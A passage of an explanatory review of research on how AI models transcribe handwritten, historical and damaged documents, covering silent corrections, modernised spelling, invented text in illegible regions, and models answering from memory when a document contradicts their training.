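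Under the fidelity rule, Gemini made about as many errors as traditional OCR on this document. Because only Gemini received the rule, the comparison doesn't show that it is more faithful than the other tools.

### Students' mistakes in handwriting

Handwriting gives a model more reason to rely on context, but a student's mistakes are often what the teacher most needs to see. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics*, used GPT-4.1-mini to transcribe calculus quizzes at the University of California, Irvine. One student had written 3 + 2 = 6. Without an instruction about errors, the model changed this to 3 + 2 = 5 in one of three runs. When told not to correct mathematical or logical errors or typos, it kept the 6 in repeated runs. With that instruction, fewer than 2% of all their samples still contained such a correction.

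The researchers also put the quiz question in the prompt, because knowing the question helps the model read bad handwriting. On a difficult set of 171 answers, they judged 84% of the model's transcriptions acceptable, against 55% for Mathpix, a tool designed to transcribe mathematics literally. They counted a transcription as acceptable if it was good enough for grading, and they rated one almost perfect even though the model had added brackets that the student had left out. This standard may be fair to a student who knew the method but wrote it carelessly, but it measures how well the model recovered the text the student intended.

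*EDU-CIRCUIT-HW* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a larger range of models on homework from a university course on electrical circuits. It compared their transcriptions of 513 handwritten solutions with expert-checked versions. The best model, Gemini-3-Pro, made at least one error in 38% of the solutions. The figure was 72% for GPT-5.1, 81% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 85% for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. The comparison may favour Google's models, because Gemini-2.5-Pro produced the drafts that the experts started from and also counted the errors.

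Many of the errors were small changes to symbols. The models read −15 as −5 and 84.37° as 89.37°, and they confused 1 + R₆/R₄ with (1 + R₆)/R₄, which differ in handwriting only in the length of the fraction bar. In one solution, Gemini-2.5-Pro dropped a minus sign from a correct derivative and read "t ≥ 0" as "+ 20". It also described a circuit as in series when the student had drawn it in parallel.

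Sun and colleagues told the two Qwen3-VL models not to complete formulas, add missing steps or describe diagrams that the student didn't draw. Their prompt also included the rule "PRESERVE ERRORS". If the student wrote F = m, for example, the model must not write F = ma. The other four models got a milder prompt that asked for accuracy. The two Qwen models came third and last of the six, with errors in 62% and 85% of solutions. Since nobody ran either model with the milder prompt, these results don't show whether the stricter one helped.

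GPT-5.1 then graded the solutions from the transcriptions. Its deductions exactly matched the reference grades for 74.5% of solutions when it used the experts' transcriptions, 74.3% when it used Gemini-3-Pro's, and 56.9% when it used Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's. Depending on the model, between 8% and 20% of transcription errors led to a wrong grade, so a teacher who checked only the grades would miss most of them.

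The wrong grades were mostly deductions that students didn't deserve, as one would expect, since losing a minus sign can make correct work look wrong. Sun and colleagues had GPT-5.1 check solutions that had lost points for transcription errors, and they sent unclear cases to a teaching assistant. This raised exact agreement by 4.5 points for transcriptions by Gemini-2.5-Pro and by 8.9 points for those by GPT-5.1, while the teaching assistant regraded fewer than 5% of the solutions. This check can't catch a transcription that corrects a student's mistake, such as changing 3 + 2 = 6 to 3 + 2 = 5, because the student loses no points for that line and nobody looks at it again.

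### The name that a model was told to keep

A model can also break an explicit rule when its input is text, with no image to misread. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation*, Tichý, Marklová and colleagues (2026) gave models 7,489 words in context from English texts of 1500–1650. They asked for the modern spelling of each word but told the models to leave proper names unchanged. The most accurate model, GLM-5.2, matched the reference answer for 98% of the words, but it changed "Iuppyter" to "Jupiter".

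The letters were already in the prompt as text, so the model had no visual evidence to weigh against its expectations. It had been told to modernise the text but not the names, and in this case it modernised a name anyway. Tichý and colleagues describe failures to follow the rule on names as a recurring problem but don't say how many there were.

A request for a lightly normalised transcription makes the same two demands. Asking for the literal text first, as editors do, lets a reader find any name the model shouldn't have changed.

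### How to write the instruction

An instruction for literal transcription could look like this:

> Copy the text on this page exactly, including any misprints, unusual spellings or wrong facts. Leave out running headers and page numbers, and rejoin words split by a hyphen at the end of a line. Do not change anything else, including spelling, grammar, punctuation, names and numbers, even if the change would make the text easier to read. For example, keep "the goverment", "she have left", "Jonh" and "4 + 3 = 8" as they are, and keep "form" even if the writer clearly meant "from". List suspected mistakes in the notes field, never in the transcription.

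A transcription instruction should list every change the model may make. "Transcribe exactly but tidy the layout", for example, leaves the model to decide whether a double space, a dash or an inconsistent quotation mark counts as layout.

Ranking fidelity above readability matters because document conversion usually has several aims. Requests for neat headings, working footnotes and accessible tables give the model many reasons to polish the document. The DAISY Consortium's rule settles any conflict between those aims by ending with "Fidelity to the source always outranks readability". The consortium repeated the rule in the part of the prompt that specifies the output.

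Examples show the model what "exactly" means. They should cover the kinds of error the document is likely to contain, including at least one valid word in the wrong place, because a model may take "misprint" to mean only a string that isn't a word. For mathematics, an example should show a wrong result. Invented examples are better than ones taken from the document. If the prompt contains the document's misprint "theme", seeing "theme" copied correctly in the output is little evidence of how the model will treat the next misprint.

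The warning about errors should match the document. Lee and colleagues warned of random character sequences, which was accurate for their altered pages, but such sequences would be unlikely in a printed novel. An exaggerated warning might lead a model to see errors that aren't there, which is one possible reason for the extra mistakes on clean pages. Anyone who writes such a prompt should therefore test it on both clean pages and pages with known errors.

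A prompt that includes background, such as the question a student was answering, should tell the model to use it only to make out unclear writing. Text that nobody can read needs a separate rule, which the next section covers.

Nobody has tested these elements separately. Lee and colleagues changed the warning together with the order not to correct, and the DAISY Consortium added the order to copy verbatim, the list of permitted changes and the ranking all at once. The case for each element therefore rests partly on common sense. There is stronger evidence that some explicit instruction reduces rewriting but doesn't eliminate it.

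An instruction also can't help with a tool that doesn't accept one. Marker made the same seven changes in all seven of the consortium's runs, at three different price levels. Someone who needs to keep "denturist" would have to correct the output by hand or use another tool.

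## Old and damaged documents: modernised spelling, invented text and unread gaps

On a sharp modern page, the print is nearly always clear enough to identify each word. Old and damaged pages give weaker evidence, because ink fades, paper tears and microfilm loses detail. A model's predictions are also less reliable on old pages, because spellings and letters that were ordinary when the page was printed are rare in its training data. The model often assigns a high probability to the modern form when the page has the older one.

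Eighteenth-century printers, for example, used both "antient" and "ancient". Suppose books of the period use "antient" one time in three, while a model's training text uses it once for every 1,000 uses of "ancient". A faded scan might favour the "t" by 50 to 1, and a sharp one by 100,000 to 1. With these invented numbers, the formula from the first section gives the following probabilities for "antient".

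| Scan | Modern expectations (1 to 1,000) | Expectations that suit the period (1 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Faded | about 5% | about 96% |
| Sharp | about 99% | over 99.99% |

Either a better scan or a better knowledge of the period would be enough to get the word right.

Karamolegkou and colleagues measured how much models depend on familiar spelling in Ancient Greek and Arabic. On clearly printed, computer-generated pages, shuffling the words raised the median character error rate of five vision-language models by at most 1.65 percentage points. Heavily scrambling the letters raised it by 10.6 to 42.5 points, compared with 2.5 to 6.1 for two traditional systems. The models may have been repairing the strange words or just misreading unfamiliar letter sequences. Either is a problem on old pages, where the spelling is often unfamiliar.

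Training on historical documents helps models read them. *Churro* (2025) presents a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way, which beat every larger model in its developers' tests. It scored 82.3% on printed pages and 70.1% on handwritten ones, so old handwriting remains hard even for a specialised model.

### Microfilm from the Uruguayan dictatorship

The Berrutti Archive holds more than 3 million pages on microfilm, mostly from the military dictatorship that ruled Uruguay from 1973 to 1985. Such archives help investigators reconstruct state violence and identify its victims. For *When Low CER is Not Enough*, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues tested 17 systems on 175 pages that Uruguay's human rights institution had cleared for release. Most of the archive is typewritten, and the scans are very noisy, with no shades of grey. The archive is too sensitive to send to an outside service, so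 the researchers tested only systems they could run on their own machines, which excluded Gemini, GPT and Claude.

Systems that accepted free-form instructions received a prompt to preserve spelling, abbreviations, dates and numbers, and to write "[ilegible]" (Spanish for "illegible") wherever the text was unreadable. The prompt also included the instruction "Do not invent missing text". Systems with their own fixed prompts used those instead.

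The table shows six of the results.

| System | Type | Character error, median | Character error, mean | Word error, median | Word error, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 with reasoning | General | 1.72% | 11.17% | 5.01% | 15.12% |
| Gemma 4 | General | 3.27% | 10.06% | 9.40% | 24.29% |
| Surya-OCR | OCR-specialised | 4.00% | 8.87% | 11.38% | 19.13% |
| DeepSeek-OCR2 | OCR-specialised | 6.20% | 22.45% | 16.14% | 43.65% |
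| docTR | Traditional | 5.74% | 10.23% | 25.15% | 31.43% |
| Tesseract | Traditional | 11.86% | 20.92% | 29.63% | 41.21% |

Qwen has the lowest median error in the test, which is the error on the middle page when its pages are sorted from best to worst. Its mean error across all pages is more than six times its median because it fails badly on a few pages. If nine pages in ten had the median error, the tenth would need an error of about 96% to produce that mean.

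Gardella and colleagues conclude that vision-language models consistently beat traditional OCR, but this depends on the measure. On mean character error, docTR beat nine of the 14 vision-language model results, including Qwen's with reasoning. But docTR got far more words wrong than Qwen, probably because its misread letters were spread over many words. The median error may matter most to a historian who reads one page beside its scan, while the mean matters more to someone who converts 3 million pages and will look at few of them.

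### Four ways the transcriptions failed

The researchers also read the transcriptions and found four recurring kinds of failure:

- Models left out text at the beginning, middle or end of a page, or got stuck repeating the same few characters. The repetition often began at a long row of dots, which is common on forms.
- They corrected some misspellings and kept others, as in the Qwen example in the previous section.
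- They added words that match nothing on the page, including extra names in lists of names.
- They replaced a person's name with another person's, or one country with another.

Missing text and repetition show up clearly in the error rates, but the other failures hardly affect them.

Damage doesn't explain all of these failures. According to Gardella and colleagues, models added names to lists even where the print was clear, and most of the names and countries they swapped were also legible. They usually replaced a person with another person or a country with another country, so the sentences still made sense. In an archive that people use to identify victims, an added or swapped name could lead an investigator to look for someone who was never on the list, and a swap also removes the original name.

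Surya-OCR corrected the spelling in these Spanish documents less than the other vision-language models did, but it often read ambiguous letters as English words. It may have learned mostly from English. If so, it made fewer corrections because it had learned little Spanish, and the same wouldn't hold for English pages.

The study describes these failures without counting them, so it can't show which model is safest for names.

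### Words for a region with nothing to read

Some parts of the microfilm are so damaged that no text survives. Gardella and colleagues show the output of vision-language models for one such region. Most of these models wrote plausible words, and the words differed between models. The researchers report that this happened even when the prompt asked the models to mark unreadable text.

This is the clearest case of models reconstructing text from their priors, because they had no other information. Priors vary with training, which would explain why the models disagreed.

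It isn't clear why the instruction failed. A model that generates text token by token will write "[ilegible]" only if it gives the start of that mark a higher probability than any ordinary word. Training data may contain few such marks, since published transcriptions seldom leave gaps. The prompt may not have helped either, because it allowed the mark "only for unreadable text" but didn't forbid guessing. Researchers have begun to train models to leave out unreadable characters, as a later section describes.

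Models can also invent text on nearly empty pages in better-preserved books. FineBooks, a joint project of the AI company Hugging Face and the research group EleutherAI, compares models in its *BHL OCR Leaderboard* on 2,165 pages from six natural-history volumes of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Experts had transcribed these pages years earlier. FineBooks reports that a model can read full pages well and still produce "runaway hallucination on near-empty pages". Tests on old books should therefore include their blank leaves and half-empty title pages.

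The leaderboard also scores every transcription twice. One score requires the long s (ſ), an old form of the letter that looks much like an f, and the other accepts an ordinary s in its place. A reader who wants searchable text can use the lenient score, and an editor who needs the letters as printed can use the strict one.

### Letters that are too modern or too old

Russian books of the eighteenth century are a good test of whether a model preserves old spelling, because the alphabet changed before and after them. Peter the Great's reform of 1708–1710 introduced a simpler typeface, the Civil font, and removed several medieval letters. A reform in 1918 removed more, including ѣ, and dropped the hard sign ъ from the ends of words. A faithful transcription of a book from 1780 should therefore keep ѣ and the final ъ but normally contain none of the medieval letters.

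Levchenko (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR*, tested 12 models on 1,029 pages from 428 books of this period. The pages came from a restricted library collection and had never been transcribed, so the models couldn't have memorised the text. Levchenko used two measures of historical accuracy alongside the usual error rates:

- The *historical character preservation rate* is the share of the period's special letters, such as ѣ, that the transcription keeps.
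- The *archaic insertion rate* measures how often the transcription contains letters that had already gone out of use.

The insertion rate and the preservation rate are both necessary. A model that modernised every letter would have a perfect insertion rate but a preservation rate of zero, while one that added medieval letters in the wrong places could still preserve most of those that belong. Both measures need a list of the relevant letters for the collection, which Levchenko thinks a trial on 10–20 pages can usually supply.

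Every model did worse on the historical letters than on the text as a whole. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate, got 3.4% of all characters wrong but 9.8% of the historical ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash got 6.1% of all characters wrong and 32% of the historical ones, so someone who looked only at its overall error rate would think its transcriptions were better than they are at preserving the old spelling.

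Models also made the opposite mistake. GPT-4o put archaic letters into 59% of its files. In one line it spelled десяти ("ten") with a medieval letter in place of the printed я. A companion study, Levchenko's *Building Historical Corpora with Multimodal LLMs* (2025), gives the average number of such insertions per page for several other models. Gemini 2.5 Flash had 1.06, GPT-4.1 had 0.32, Gemini 2.5 Pro had 0.02 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had none. One stray letter per page barely changes the error rate, but it could mislead a scholar who uses the letters to date a text or trace its printer.

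The prompt's instruction to preserve the "Old Russian orthography" may have encouraged these insertions, because "Old Russian" often refers to the medieval language. With a longer prompt in Russian that named the reforms, listed the letters to expect and stated that the medieval ones were absent, the models preserved significantly more of the period's letters. Insertions fell from 0.23 to 0.13 per page, but that difference could be due to chance. A longer prompt in English sometimes increased errors, but it didn't mention that the medieval letters were absent, so the different results may not be due to the prompt's language.

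### How modernised editions may teach the habit

Levchenko attributes the modernised letters partly to editors' changes to the texts that models are trained on. After 1918, Russian publishers reprinted older literature in the new spelling, and the Russian National Corpus, a large digital collection, also modernises historical texts. A model trained on Tolstoy has therefore mostly been given his work in a spelling he never used. When it processes a page containing дѣло ("matter"), nearly all its training favours the modern дело.

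If this is right, silent corrections accumulate. Editors modernise a text for readers' convenience, and the edition becomes training data. A model that learns from it modernises the next text it transcribes, and that transcription can become training data too. The same could happen in English with the tidied editions of letters described earlier.

The explanation is plausible, but nobody outside the companies can inspect the training data, and Levchenko calls the causal link "partially inferential". The results also fit the explanation only partly. Models did replace ѣ with the modern е, but in at most about 6% of cases, even in the worst group of models. They most often lost the letter ї, which has two dots. Depending on the model, they kept only 2% to 30% of these and usually wrote і, with one dot. Levchenko treats this as modernisation, but Russian also abolished і in 1918, and a modern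 edition would have и. The missing dot could come from nineteenth-century spelling or from a model failing to detect a very small mark.

Some other errors are visual. Claude models often turned ъ into a capital, apparently because printers set it slightly high on the line. Many models confused т with ш, which look alike in this type, even where the rest of the word would have shown which was right. In those cases the models should have relied *more* on their knowledge of Russian.

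Levchenko suggests that models insert medieval letters because they treat "old" as a single style and can't match letters to periods without dates attached to their training texts. This may describe the weaker models quite well, but it goes too far for models in general, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet inserted no archaic letters, Gemini 2.5 Pro very few, and a better prompt helped with preservation.

### A more accurate system that changes the spelling

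One way to keep old spelling might be to train a model on exact transcriptions. In *Error Patterns in Historical OCR*, Vesalainen, Mäkelä and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen2.5-VL, a general vision-language model, and TrOCR, a smaller network built only to recognise text. They trained both on about 195,000 images of single lines, with transcriptions that kept the original spelling and the long s, and tested them on about 10,000 lines of English print, mostly from the eighteenth century.

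Qwen was clearly more accurate than TrOCR. It got 0.60% of characters and 2.5% of words wrong, while TrOCR got 1.05% and 3.9% wrong. Qwen's advantage was larger on poor black-and-white scans than on colour ones. But the two systems made different kinds of mistake.

| Printed text | Output | System |
|---|---|---|
| Antient history | Ancient history | Qwen |
| imploy their thoughts | employ their thoughts | Qwen |
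| rigorously enforced | merely enforced | Qwen |
| Groans of the Britains | Gentleman of the Britains | Qwen |
| Cæsar | Caesar | Both |
| lords of, see Lords | jects of, see hards | TrOCR |

A reader would notice that something is wrong with "see hards". "Merely enforced" reads perfectly well and almost reverses the meaning.

TrOCR also normalised some text. Both systems split letters such as "æ", and Vesalainen and colleagues found similar overall rates once they had accounted for the long s. But only Qwen modernised the spelling of whole words. The researchers give examples of this but don't say how often it happened.

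Cutting the page into lines may have made some of Qwen's substitutions more likely. For example, Qwen changed "tarded not the execution" to "seemed not the execution". The printed "tarded" is apparently the end of "retarded", which was split across two lines, and a model given only the second line would not have the start of the word.

Vesalainen and colleagues argue that the lower error rate may outweigh the risk of normalisation, even for demanding editorial work, if editors understand the risk and watch for it. Their argument seems right for searching and for first drafts that somebody will check, but it is less convincing for research on spelling. Suppose a historian wants to know when "antient" gave way to "ancient". Qwen's changes all make the shift look earlier than it was, and adding more books to the study wouldn't cancel them out, whereas TrOCR makes more mistakes but they are less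 biased in one direction.

A model may produce a fluent wrong word even when it is using the page. Karamolegkou and colleagues compared the probability of each token with and without the image. In Greek texts, olmOCR's fluent wrong words depended less on the image than its misread letters did, as one would expect of guesses. Qwen3-VL-8B's fluent wrong words depended on the image more than its misread letters did, so something on the page probably helped to trigger them.

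### Signs that are not quite words

Models also tend to misread signs and labels in photographs as familiar words. Liu, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *When Semantics Mislead Vision*, edited a photograph of a motel sign to read "MMOTEL" and one of a door sign to read "PULLa". The models they tested still answered "MOTEL" and "PULL".

They then built a test of 1,730 questions about text in photographs, choosing many isolated numbers, incomplete words and rare strings. People scored 96.8 out of 100 and GPT-4o scored 45.3, though newer models may do better. GPT-4o's low score isn't all due to guessing, because the test also includes partly hidden text, low contrast and unusual lettering.

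To find the cause, the researchers measured how strongly each layer of a system's language model favoured the wrong answer over the right one, and how much of the layer's attention fell on the text in the image. Layers that attended more to the text favoured the wrong answer less. This is only a correlation, but they also tested a fix based on it. They took the layer with the most attention on the text and mixed its internal state into the final one at a weight of 10%. Without any retraining, this raised two models' scores by 4.1 and 5.5 points, but a third's by only 0.6. So attention seems to explain part of the problem. Prompting a model to look at the text region before answering added just 0.3 points.

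### What expectations can recover

The case for letting models rely on what a text probably says is strongest when the text is hard to see. In *Hawkeye* (Tang and Shin, 2026), volunteers filmed packets, books and other objects while walking backwards, so that the text shrank and blurred. The researchers took the correct text from the close-up at the start of each video. They scored each system from 0 to 1 on how many of the words it recovered and how much of its output was right, ignoring word order. On the close-ups, a traditional OCR service from Google scored 0.82 and Hawkeye, a vision-language model the researchers had trained on such videos, scored 0.89. Over all the frames, two other traditional systems scored 0.30 and 0.16, and Hawkeye scored 0.73. GPT-6 Astra, a far larger model, did about as well as Hawkeye on the whole test.

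Context explains part of this advantage. On a food packet, "Calories" is very likely to follow "Nutrition Facts". A whole page of old print provides similar context. In Levchenko's test, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 3.4% of characters wrong when it saw the whole page and 9.4% when it saw one line at a time, though Claude models did slightly better with single lines.

The same experiment shows why readers need to know which words are guesses. Training raised the share of words that the smaller version of Hawkeye read correctly from 57% to 70%, and cut the number of words it added from 1.83 to 0.80 per word actually present. Even after training, for every ten words on an object, the model gets seven right and adds eight that aren't there. Some of these are repetition loops, which are easy to spot, but a reader can't identify the rest without a clearer view of the object. Tang and Shin also warn that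 some of the training labels may have included text that was no longer visible in the frame, which would reward guessing.

A model can use its expectations to recover some kinds of text much better than others. Tang and Shin give the example of a blurred medicine bottle, where a model can work out the word "Dosage" even if it can't make out the "D" and the "g". It can't work out the number after that word in the same way, yet names, dates and quantities are usually what people most want from a damaged document.

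Passing the finished transcription to a second model for correction is riskier if that model can't see the page, because it can then rely only on what wording is likely. Levchenko found that correction without the image consistently made transcriptions worse. Karamolegkou and colleagues found that it improved the output of four of the seven systems on Greek but worsened six of the seven on Arabic.

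A model should be free to guess at a faded word if it marks the guess. For a historian reading a damaged letter, "probably 'Thursday'" is more useful than a gap, but a gap is better than an unmarked "Thursday" that the model made up.

### A rule for unreadable text

An instruction for an old or damaged page needs a rule for gaps as well as a rule against correction. It could use the plain wording for gaps that survives copying:

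> If you can't make out a letter, write [?] in its place. For a longer gap, write "[about three letters illegible]" or "[rest of line illegible]". Do this even if you are sure what the missing words were, and put your guess in the notes field with your reasons. Write nothing for stains, ornaments or blank areas. If you leave out any other part of the page, say which part. This book was printed in Russia in 1785. Keep ѣ, ї and the final ъ wherever they appear. Medieval letters such as ѡ are unlikely, but keep any that are clearly printed.

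The sentence about ornaments is there because some models in Levchenko's test turned printed decorations into symbols. The details about the period improve the model's predictions, as in the right-hand column of the table for "antient". They should describe what is likely without forbidding anything, because a book from 1785 might quote an older text in its original letters.

The prompt in *DDVR-Net* (2026), a study of historical pages in Tibetan, Mongolian and Uyghur, goes further by requiring the model to label every character "clear", "partial" or "severe", according to how visible it is. The model may still restore damaged characters. Software could then replace every "severe" character with a gap for one reader and show the restoration to another. This only works if the labels are accurate, and a model that fails to detect its own guesses will label them "clear".

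The Uruguayan test suggests that such instructions are not enough by themselves. If a model transcribes a badly damaged page without marking any gaps, it has probably filled in some of the missing text.

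## Answering from a document that contradicts what the model learned

A model can read every word of a document correctly and still answer a question about it from memory. This risk is greatest when the document contradicts what the model learned in training, which is called a *document-memory conflict*. Researchers who study these conflicts usually supply the document as text, so misread letters can't explain a wrong answer.

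### Swapping one fact in a passage

In the standard experiment, researchers take a question that a model answers correctly from a passage, replace the answer in the passage with something else, and ask again. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a passage about the First World War, edited to read "The United States declared war on Taiwan on April 6, 1917". When asked whom the United States fought, the model still answered Germany.

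They sorted the answers into the original one, the substitute and anything else, and used the first two to compute

memorization ratio = original answers / (original answers + substitute answers)

Suppose a model gives the original answer 20 times, the substitute 50 times and some other answer 30 times. Its ratio is 20/70, or about 29%. The other 30 answers don't affect the ratio, although they don't match the passage either.

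Longpre and colleagues tested versions of T5, an early Google language model, that they had trained to answer questions from retrieved passages. They replaced the original answer in each test passage with a substitute. Versions trained on search-engine questions gave the substitute at most slightly more than half the time, and gave the original up to 20% of the time. Versions trained on news questions gave the original up to 75% of the time. Larger versions relied on memory more. This reliance came partly from training, where the retrieved passages often didn't contain the answer, so the models learned to rely on them less. When the training passages always contained the answer, the models relied on memory much less.

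Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, seemed to find the opposite. They had ChatGPT write whole new passages supporting a wrong answer, such as one that called Néma the capital of France and described its royal palace and government offices. Eight models, including GPT-4, mostly accepted such passages.

The two results are compatible, because Xie and colleagues also tried simple swaps on their own models and found that the models tended to keep the answers they had learned. A swap leaves clues to the original answer that a newly written passage doesn't contain. For example, one swapped passage stated that London, the capital of the USA, has the Washington Monument. ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C.", and the mention of the monument may have helped.

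A real document with one wrong name or date is more like the swapped passage, since the rest of it still supports the right answer. The result in which models kept their remembered answer is therefore more relevant to anyone who needs a model to report a document's mistakes. Models also tended to keep that answer when given one passage that supported it and another that contradicted it.

### A one-sentence contradiction in 2026

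*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) argues that studies disagree because they test three different situations. If a model sees only a document, its answer depends mainly on how convincing the document is. If the model has already given its own answer, how well it knows the fact matters more. If the instruction names the source to use, the instruction matters most.

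He tested this on five models with questions mostly about films, books and other creative works. Each "document" was one false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film. The table shows how often each model gave the document's answer. The first two columns cover about 450 questions and the last two cover 100.

| Model | Document alone | After the model's own answer | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
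|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 100% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 100% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 100% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 100% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 100% | 51% |

The instruction to use only the document helped Llama most and made little difference to the other four models, which followed the document almost every time anyway. The opposite instruction, which warned that the document might contain errors, worked well on Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini, but DeepSeek and Llama often still gave the document's answer.

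The second column applies when someone asks a question before uploading the document. In that order, GPT-5.5 switched to the document's answer for 95% of the most obscure subjects but only 71% of the most famous. Starting a new conversation before asking for a report avoids this problem.

These figures probably make document-following look easier than it is. Without a document, the models answered only 40–62% of the questions correctly, so they often had no correct memory to override. A single sentence is also little evidence against what a model learned. The scoring checked for names in the answer, which doesn't show whether the model warned that the document was wrong.

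### What GPT-5.2's fall from 89.2% to 33.7% measured

Jeripity Venkata also cites *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025), in which GPT-5.2's accuracy was 89.2% when a passage agreed with its memory, 33.7% when the passage plausibly contradicted it and 71.8% when the contradiction was implausible. The task was to ignore the passage and answer from memory, and an answer counted as correct if it matched the model's prior belief. The drop to 33.7% therefore suggests that the model relied on the passage when it should have ignored it, rather than that it failed to follow the passage.

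One of the questions is what made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. If a model believes that a boulder made them, a passage crediting the gravity of Mars is a plausible contradiction, and one crediting a witch's dance party is an implausible one. Many of the plausible passages came from collections of questions with more than one defensible answer, so a lower score doesn't always mean that the passage led the model to accept something false.

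The researchers also gave the models the reverse instruction, to answer only from the passage, and a third task, to copy out the sentence containing the answer. The results for Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, show how much the task matters.

| Task | Passage agrees with memory | Plausible contradiction | Implausible contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the relevant sentence | 78.4 | 79.5 | 81.2 |
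| Answer only from the passage | 87.4 | 70.2 | 41.6 |
| Ignore the passage | 76.7 | 25.7 | 48.4 |

The first row uses a score that gives credit for partial matches, so only its change from left to right can be compared with the other rows. Contradictions did not impair copying, but they greatly impaired answering, even under an instruction to use only the passage. Under that instruction, GPT-5.2 also scored about 31 points lower on implausible passages than on passages that agreed with what it had learned.

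This is much worse than the 100% in the one-sentence test, though the models and questions were different, and the passages were longer and often required some inference. A more strongly worded instruction doesn't reliably help. When Sun and colleagues changed "Try to answer based on" to "You MUST strictly and exclusively use", the average score across their tasks rose by about 4 points for Mistral-7B and fell by about 14 for OLMo2-7B.

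Models did badly at reporting a disagreement between two passages. The prompt asked them to reflect both passages, even if the answers contradicted each other, and to list every correct choice. When the contradiction was plausible, Qwen2.5-7B chose exactly the right pair of answers only 1.3% of the time. Someone comparing two documents should ask about each one separately.

### The same document with invented names

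Some errors occur because a document is unfamiliar. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) started with the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on well-known subjects, such as the Apollo programme, and 12 questions on each. The researchers then made ten versions of every document with invented names, dates and numbers. They used rules to keep each version consistent so that, for example, the dead and injured still added up to the total casualties.

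Some questions required reasoning and had answers that changed with the names and numbers. On these, all nine models did 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points worse with the invented versions. The largest drop on any one type of question was 15.7 points, for a small OLMo model. Across all the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most accurate model, but its accuracy fell from 95.7% to 92.3%, so it made almost 80% more errors.

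Only 1.0–3.2% of the wrong answers to reasoning questions matched the real-world fact, which suggests that the models were not simply recalling the real article. Familiar material seems to make reasoning easier in some other way, but Tighidet and colleagues do not settle how. A reviewer who checks only for real-world facts substituted for the document's own would miss nearly all of these reasoning errors.

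Accuracy was generally lowest when about half the details in a document were invented and the rest were real. These mixed documents contradicted much of what a model had learned, whereas a wholly invented document contradicts little of it. Real documents with errors usually resemble the mixed ones, with a false statement about a familiar person or place among many true statements.

### Why no single part of the model settles it

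Researchers have looked inside models for the parts that determine whether they answer from the document or from what they learned in training. Many have studied attention heads, components that carry information from earlier words to the point where the model produces its next one. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) describes "memory heads", which bring in learned facts, and "context heads", which bring in facts from the prompt. Disabling memory heads pushed models towards the document, and disabling context heads had the opposite effect.

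The division is less stable than those names suggest. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, switched off heads in Gemma-2b, a small Google model, while it answered questions about capital cities. Switching off one head raised the probability of the prompt's answer by 13 percentage points when the prompt contained a single false sentence, but lowered it by 17 points when the prompt contained a coherent false paragraph. Two of the four most influential heads reversed their effect in this way.

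Interventions that worked separately could also interfere with each other. With the false paragraph, the remembered answer had a probability of 3%. Disabling the three most helpful heads raised it to 24%, but disabling ten raised it only to 14%. A head's effect apparently depends on the input it receives from the rest of the model, so engineers can't simply find one component that controls whether the model uses the document.

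The wording of a question can have an even larger effect. In *Memory vs. Context*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 openly available models with prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". They also tried unfinished sentences, including one that began "Of course, the capital of Poland is". Switching between those two forms changed how often Qwen3-14B gave the remembered capital by 95 percentage points.

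Larger models tended to rely more on memory, but the training that turns a basic model into an assistant had no consistent effect. It increased reliance on memory by an average of 21 points in one group of Ministral models and reduced it by 13 in Qwen3. The largest model tested had 32 billion parameters, and commercial assistants may be less sensitive to phrasing. Still, Fouilhé and colleagues give good reason to distrust general claims that a model "follows documents". A user who needs to know should test the model with the wording they plan to use.

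### One question in four wordings

The wording of a question can affect a model's answer, as the altered passage about the First World War shows. The passage states that the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917.

| Question | What it asks for | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Whom did the US declare war on in April 1917?" | Unclear, but probably the fact | "Germany. The passage says Taiwan, which is wrong." |
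| "Using only this passage, whom did the US declare war on?" | An answer with no outside information | "Taiwan, according to the passage." |
| "According to the author, whom did the US declare war on?" | The author's claim | "The author says it was Taiwan." |
| "From your own knowledge, whom did the US declare war on?" | The fact | "Germany." |

The second and third answers need a separate warning that the claim is false, unless the instructions rule out any comment.

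The one-sentence tests suggest that a current model might well answer "Taiwan" when given the first wording, which would mislead a reader who wanted the fact. Answering "Germany" without comment would mislead a reader who wanted the passage's claim.

The instruction "using only this passage" restricts where the answer comes from, but the model can still state that answer as a fact. A model that replies only "Taiwan" has followed the instruction. If the user then pastes the answer into an essay, readers can't tell that it came from a faulty passage.

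The phrase "according to the author" makes the answer a report of somebody's claim, like "the letter says 1.25 mg". Some evidence suggests that it also affects how models behave. *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models* (Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reported that models kept closer to a passage when the prompt presented it as somebody's statement and asked for that person's opinion. Those models are now old, and Fouilhé and colleagues didn't include an attributed question in their comparison.

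The phrase "according to the author" is ambiguous when the goal is literal reporting, because it can also refer to what the author meant. Suppose a page gives a bridge's opening year as 1793, but the author intended 1973. Both years are fair answers to "According to the author, when did the bridge open?", but only 1793 answers "What year is printed on the page?" Authors also repeat claims in order to reject them, so a claim in a document isn't always the author's.

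It is probably safest to ask the model for the evidence and the answer together, as in "Copy the sentence that gives the date, then answer from it". Copying was the only task in *Task Matters* that contradictions didn't harm, and the user can search the document for the copied sentence.

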